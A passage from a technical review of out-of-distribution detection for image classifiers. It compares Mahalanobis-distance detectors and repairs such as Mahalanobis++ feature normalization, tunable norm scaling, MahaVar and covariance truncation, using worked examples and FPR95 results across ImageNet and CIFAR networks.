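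Overlap between training outliers and test sets would make transfer look better than it is. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the OOD images for training, tuning and testing separate, which the first version did not ensure. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) goes further and takes its training outliers from one group of OOD data and its test data from another. Such tests are still rare in some fields. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) found little research on how the choice of outliers affects results.

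### Do Mahalanobis scores improve too?

The main experiments do not show whether training on examples of unfamiliar inputs helps MD. Liu, Katz-Samuels, Du and their colleagues all used MD only as a baseline, computed on networks trained without such examples.

Two other papers combine outlier training with Mahalanobis distances. *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) applies the 2018 Mahalanobis detector to a network trained with outliers. But it tunes the detector on validation data that includes OOD images, so the experiment is weak evidence about the untuned version now in use. *Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) replaces the last layer with Mahalanobis distances to trainable class centres and trains the whole network with outliers. This shows that outlier training can be built around Mahalanobis distances,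 but not that it improves a Mahalanobis detector fitted afterwards.

The losses give mixed reasons to expect an improvement. L_OE is lowest for an outlier when all its logits are equal. In the earlier two-class example, the logits are equal wherever the first feature is zero, whatever the other features are. When there are many uninformative features, RMD detects inputs midway between the classes much better than MD does. Outlier exposure may therefore help RMD more than MD.

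Energy training could even make MD worse. If the last layer of a ten-class network has no biases, a feature vector of zero gives ten logits of zero and an energy of −log 10, or about −2.3. This is above the outlier margin of −5, so the network can satisfy the loss by shortening the feature vectors of outliers. The energy score would then reject these inputs, but on networks like SwinV2, MD tends to accept inputs with short feature vectors.

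## Can the detector be repaired without retraining?

Dividing each image's feature vector by its length fixes many of the Mahalanobis detector's failures without changing the network's weights. Across 44 ImageNet classifiers, it lowered the detector's mean FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. On three networks where the detector had accepted many kinds of blank and synthetic images, it eliminated those failures. However, it makes far-OOD detection worse on some ResNets, and it makes up for only part of the difference between training recipes.

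### Mahalanobis++

Müller and Hein call their repair Mahalanobis++. It adds L2 normalization to the usual procedure:

1. Divide every training feature vector by its norm.
2. Compute the class means and the shared covariance from these unit-length vectors.
3. Divide a new input's feature vector by its norm, then compute the distances as before.

SSD+ and CIDER also normalize features at test time, but Müller and Hein do this for networks trained without normalization, where it was less obvious that it would help.

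An example with two features shows how the step works. Suppose a class has six training examples. Their feature vectors point at −16°, 0° and 16° from the first axis, with one vector of length 2 and one of length 10 in each direction. The detector's threshold is the largest distance among the six, so it accepts them all.

| Feature vector | Distance before normalization | Distance after normalization |
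|---|---|---|
| (9.6, 2.8), the most distant training example | 3.8 | 2 |
| (0, 1), short, unfamiliar direction | 2.6 | about 2,680 |
| (0, 10), long, unfamiliar direction | 39 | about 2,680 |
| (1, 0), short, familiar direction | 1.5 | 2 |

Before normalization, the detector accepts (0, 1), although it is at right angles to the class mean. The training vectors vary so much in length that their variance along the first axis is about 15. The input is 5.8 units from the class mean along that axis, but this adds only 2.2 to its distance. After normalization, the variance along the first axis is 0.00036, so the detector easily rejects the input.

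Normalization doesn't help with (1, 0), which is shorter than any training example but points in a familiar direction. If a blank image produced such a vector, both versions of the detector would accept it. A vector of zeros has no direction, so it needs a separate rule.

### Results on 44 networks

The table gives mean FPR95 over the 44 networks, using the near-OOD and far-OOD sets of OpenOOD v1.5.

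| OOD sets | MD | Mahalanobis++ | RMD | RMD, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 42.5% | 34.9% | 41.8% | 38.9% |
| Near-OOD | 62.5% | 52.9% | 58.8% | 53.3% |
| Far-OOD | about 29% | about 23% | about 30% | about 29% |

MD improved on 41 of the 44 networks and RMD on 39. ViM, the best of the compared detectors that do not use Mahalanobis distances, had a mean FPR95 of 41.9%.

Normalization removes most of the reason for subtracting the background distance. RMD was better than MD on near-OOD images before normalization, but afterwards the two are about equal on those images, and MD is clearly better on far-OOD ones.

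Detection improved on every set with SwinV2-B, whose norms varied widely. With this network, MD accepted 58.2% of NINCO images and Mahalanobis++ accepted 31.3%. The rate fell from 41.5% to 28.7% for textures and from 23.2% to 9.7% for OpenImage-O.

The results on the unit tests are even clearer. MD failed 5 of the 17 tests with a ConvNeXtV2, 10 with a SwinV2 and 14 with a ViT based on CLIP, while Mahalanobis++ failed none with any of the three. The feature vectors of these images evidently pointed in unfamiliar directions, but MD failed to detect this because the vectors were short.

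Normalization also made the features fit the Gaussian model better. SwinV2's variance-deviation score, which measures how much the classes differ in spread, fell from 0.26 to 0.12. The ID test images that the detector rejected came from 728 of the 1,000 classes, up from 634 but below the roughly 920 expected if all classes had the same rejection rate.

### Where normalization does not help

Three networks got worse with Mahalanobis++. Two of them are augreg ViTs, whose feature norms already varied little. Mean FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3% for the base-size version and from 21.0% to 23.9% for the large one. Developers can check for this without any OOD images by measuring how much the norms of their training features vary.

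The third network is a ResNet-50, whose mean FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. This small rise is the average of larger changes in opposite directions. For the three ordinary ResNets in the study, the table lists near-OOD and far-OOD results separately. Some far-OOD figures are approximate because they were calculated from the published averages.

| Network and detector | Near-OOD, before | Near-OOD, after | Far-OOD, before | Far-OOD, after |
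|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, MD | 75.5% | 65.4% | 32.2% | 43.1% |
| ResNet-101, MD | 73.1% | 58.7% | 27.7% | 33.4% |
| ResNet-152, MD | 71.3% | 55.5% | 26.5% | 26.8% |
| ResNet-50, RMD | 64.6% | 62.4% | 61.1% | 75.7% |
| ResNet-101, RMD | 62.8% | 59.9% | 50.8% | 71.4% |
| ResNet-152, RMD | 60.6% | 58.6% | 45.9% | 68.8% |

Near-OOD detection improved in all six rows, while far-OOD detection stayed about the same or got worse, severely so for RMD. One possible explanation, still untested, is that the norm helps separate far-OOD photographs from ID ones on these networks, so discarding it loses information.

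The problem does not affect every ResNet-50. In Kim and Yoon's tests, plain MD accepted 94% of the plants with a ResNet-50. Mahalanobis++ accepted an average of 22.22% across that network and two transformers, so it accepted at most 67% with the ResNet-50. The two groups may have used different trained weights, and Kim and Yoon's small addition to the covariance could also have affected the results.

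Müller and Hein describe the improvement on CIFAR-100 as smaller than on ImageNet, but the two are similar in their figures. Mean FPR95 on CIFAR-100, over eight networks and six OOD sets, fell from 52.5% to 44.1%. For the three ResNet-type networks it fell less, from 77.9% to 71.7%, so they still accepted most OOD images.

Kim and Yoon found larger gains with the ResNet-18 networks supplied by OpenOOD. Again averaged over six sets, FPR95 fell from 90.7% to 70.3% for networks trained on CIFAR-100, and from 66.5% to 49.6% for those trained on CIFAR-10. But on CIFAR-10 the energy score did better than either version of MD, at 39.8%.

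### Removing only part of the length

MD keeps the full length of a feature vector and Mahalanobis++ discards it. Janiak and colleagues treat these as two settings of one formula:

φ_β(z) = z / ‖z‖^β

Dividing a feature vector z by ‖z‖^β keeps its direction and changes its norm to ‖z‖^(1−β). Setting β = 0 gives ordinary Mahalanobis distance (MD), and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. For example, with β = 0.5, two vectors with norms 4 and 16 are rescaled to norms 2 and 4.

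| β | New norms | Ratio of longer to shorter |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16 and 256 | 16 |
| 0 | 4 and 16 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 and 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |

Only the ratio affects the detector's distances. The detector refits the means and covariance after the change, so multiplying all features by the same number leaves every distance unchanged.

Janiak and colleagues tried values of β from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.25. The best value varied widely between networks and also between OOD sets, so no single β can be best everywhere. They therefore choose β for each network from ID data alone:

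1. For each β, transform the features of held-out training images. Compute their local intrinsic dimension, m, and the steepness of the within-class eigenvalue slope, |s|.
2. Multiply the two to get m|s|.
3. Average the products at β = −2 and β = 2, and choose the β in between whose product is furthest from this average.

If the product has no clear turning point, the rule takes the β with the largest product.

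The main support for this rule is its results. It usually picks a β where the product peaks, although networks with a lower product tend to have lower error rates.

The table gives FPR95 averaged over the same five OOD sets. The main comparison covers 12 image transformers, and the full one covers 21.

| Network | β = 0 (MD) | β = 1 (Mahalanobis++) | Chosen β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 12 | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |
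| Mean of 21 | 40.4% | 37.6% | 37.2% |
| ViT-B, augreg | 35.7% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| ViT-B, CLIP-based | 33.5% | 27.8% | 26.4% |
| EVA02-L | 37.0% | 37.8% | 40.2% |

On the augreg ViT, the rule avoids almost all the harm that full normalization causes. It beat both fixed settings on 7 of the 12 main networks but did worse than either on EVA02-L. Most of the average gain over MD in the larger group comes from normalization itself, and choosing β adds only 0.4 points. The augreg ViT here classified 78.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 84.5% for Müller and Hein's version, so the two studies' error rates are not directly comparable.

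Janiak and colleagues plot how far the chosen β falls short of the best one but don't report the average gap. In the plot, the chosen β comes closer to the best result on each of the five OOD sets than β = 0 or β = 1 does.

### Using the distances to all classes

MD uses only the distance to the nearest class mean. A familiar image should be close to one class mean and far from the rest, so its distances should vary a lot between classes. An unfamiliar image may be moderately far from all of them. Kim and Yoon add this variance to the score of Mahalanobis++, and call the result MahaVar:

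S(x) = −minₖ Dₖ(x) + α Varₖ[Dₖ(x)]

In an example with three classes, the Mahalanobis distance between any two class means is 12, and α is 0.1.

| Input | Distances to A, B and C | Variance | Mahalanobis++ score | MahaVar score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of class A | 3, 15, 15 | 32 | −3 | 0.2 |
| Partly between the classes | 2, 8, 8 | 8 | −2 | −1.2 |
| Unusual in a direction that does not separate the classes | 100, 112, 112 | 32 | −100 | −96.8 |
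| Far beyond A, on the side away from B and C | 64, 124, 124 | 800 | −64 | 16 |

Mahalanobis++ gives the input between the classes a better score than the member of A, and MahaVar reverses this order.

The third input deviates equally from all three classes, so the deviation cancels out of the variance, as it would in RMD. MahaVar still rejects the input because its score also includes the distance to the nearest class.

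The formula can give a distant input a better score than a class mean. The fourth input lies eight standard deviations beyond the mean of A, yet it scores 16, while the mean itself scores 3.2. Normalization limits this risk because unit-length features cannot move outwards indefinitely. In Kim and Yoon's tests on ImageNet, adding the variance to unnormalized MD lowered mean FPR95 from 62.9% to 52.3%, but normalization alone lowered it to 47.4%, and the two together lowered it to 44.7%. The variance alone was almost useless, with an FPR95 of 88.9%.

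The far-OOD results below are averages over a ResNet-50, a Swin-B and a ViT-B.

| Detector | iNaturalist (plants) | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD | 47.86% | 51.38% | 56.27% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 22.22% | 35.26% | 39.24% |
| MahaVar | 16.12% | 35.83% | 36.83% |

MahaVar clearly outperformed Mahalanobis++ on plants and slightly outperformed it on OpenImage-O, but did marginally worse on textures. Most of the improvement over MD comes from normalization.

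The comparison also somewhat favours MahaVar because its α was tuned, whereas Mahalanobis++ has no setting to tune. Kim and Yoon chose α for each network using OOD validation images from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the test sets. They chose 0.05 for the ResNet-50, 0.1 for Swin-B and 0.07 for ViT-B. An α of 0.2 was too large and lowered the ResNet-50's validation AUROC from 92.75% to 89.30%. A version that uses a ratio instead of a weighted sum needs no α, and its mean FPR95 on the ResNet-50 was 39.96%, slightly better than the tuned version's 41.27%.

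Kim and Yoon explain the variance signal through neural collapse, in which the class means spread out evenly. A completely even arrangement of 1,000 class means requires at least 999 features, and ViT-B has only 768. Consistent with this explanation, MahaVar's AUROC gain over Mahalanobis++ was 0.3 points on ViT-B, compared with 1.2 points on each of the other two networks.

### Changing the covariance or adding another score

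Another repair keeps the features unchanged but removes some directions from the covariance. *ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) applies it to CLIP image encoders without fine-tuning them on the ID classes. Such an encoder may use only part of its feature space for a given dataset. The unused directions then have tiny variances, so MD greatly magnifies any noise in them.

ReMaD keeps enough of the directions with the most within-class variance to account for 99% of the total, and drops the rest. If the variance is spread over many directions, ReMaD lowers the threshold to 95%. The choice depends only on the training features, so the method needs no OOD images.

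With ImageNet-1K as the ID data, far-OOD FPR95 fell from 48.6% to 45.1% for the original CLIP encoder. For two newer encoders, it fell from 31.2% to 26.9% and from 36.7% to 29.6%. Near-OOD error rates hardly changed. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the original CLIP encoder's far-OOD FPR95 rose slightly, from 5.8% to 7.1%.

Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the low-variance directions were the most useful for detecting house numbers, but their ResNet learned its features from the ID data. Dropping directions also prevents the detector from detecting deviations along them, as using a pseudo-inverse does. Bolluyt and Comaniciu compare their method with plain MD and Euclidean distance but not with Mahalanobis++, so it is unclear whether the two repairs would work well together.

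In *COMBOOD*, Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026) add a nearest-neighbour score on normalized features to a Mahalanobis score. They compute the Mahalanobis score from the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer. They argue that normalization discards the magnitude of the features and that these extreme values restore some of it. They report better far-OOD detection than the 2018 Mahalanobis detector in all their experiments.

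### Do these repairs make special training unnecessary?

Many developers can only repair the detector, because the strongest networks are pretrained on huge datasets, some of them private. For developers who can retrain, the evidence suggests that training still matters after the detector is repaired.

The augreg and augreg2 ViTs offer the closest comparison because they share pretrained weights and differ only in fine-tuning. The table shows FPR95 from Müller and Hein, with approximate far-OOD figures derived from their averages.

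| Version | All five sets, MD | All five sets, Mahalanobis++ | Far-OOD, MD | Far-OOD, Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| augreg | 25.7% | 28.3% | 13.1% | 14.5% |
| augreg2 | 54.2% | 38.2% | 38.7% | 25.8% |

Normalization closed about half of the far-OOD gap between the two versions. Even with it, the augreg2 network accepted about twice as many far-OOD images as the augreg network did with plain MD. A suitable training recipe can therefore reduce these errors more than normalization does. But augreg was not designed for Mahalanobis detectors, and Müller and Hein do not establish why it produces such regular features. The result therefore gives developers little guidance on how to train a new network.

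A second comparison involves contrastive training. With Mahalanobis++, the ResNet-50 trained with a supervised contrastive loss accepted about 27% of far-OOD images, while the ordinary ResNet-50 accepted 43%, or 32% with plain MD. This comparison is weaker than the first because the two networks' training also differed in other ways, and an ordinary ResNet-152 with plain MD did as well as the contrastive ResNet-50.

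We can't tell from the published error rates whether Mahalanobis++ or Mahalanobis-aware training works better, or whether normalization would improve a network that already has Mahalanobis-aware training. Mclaughlin and colleagues found that this training roughly halved RMD's far-OOD errors on CIFAR-10, but they published before Mahalanobis++ appeared, and Müller and Hein did not test a network trained this way. Kim and Yoon tested Mahalanobis++ on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, but their average includes near-OOD images and handwritten digits, which Mclaughlin and colleagues' far-OOD average leaves out.
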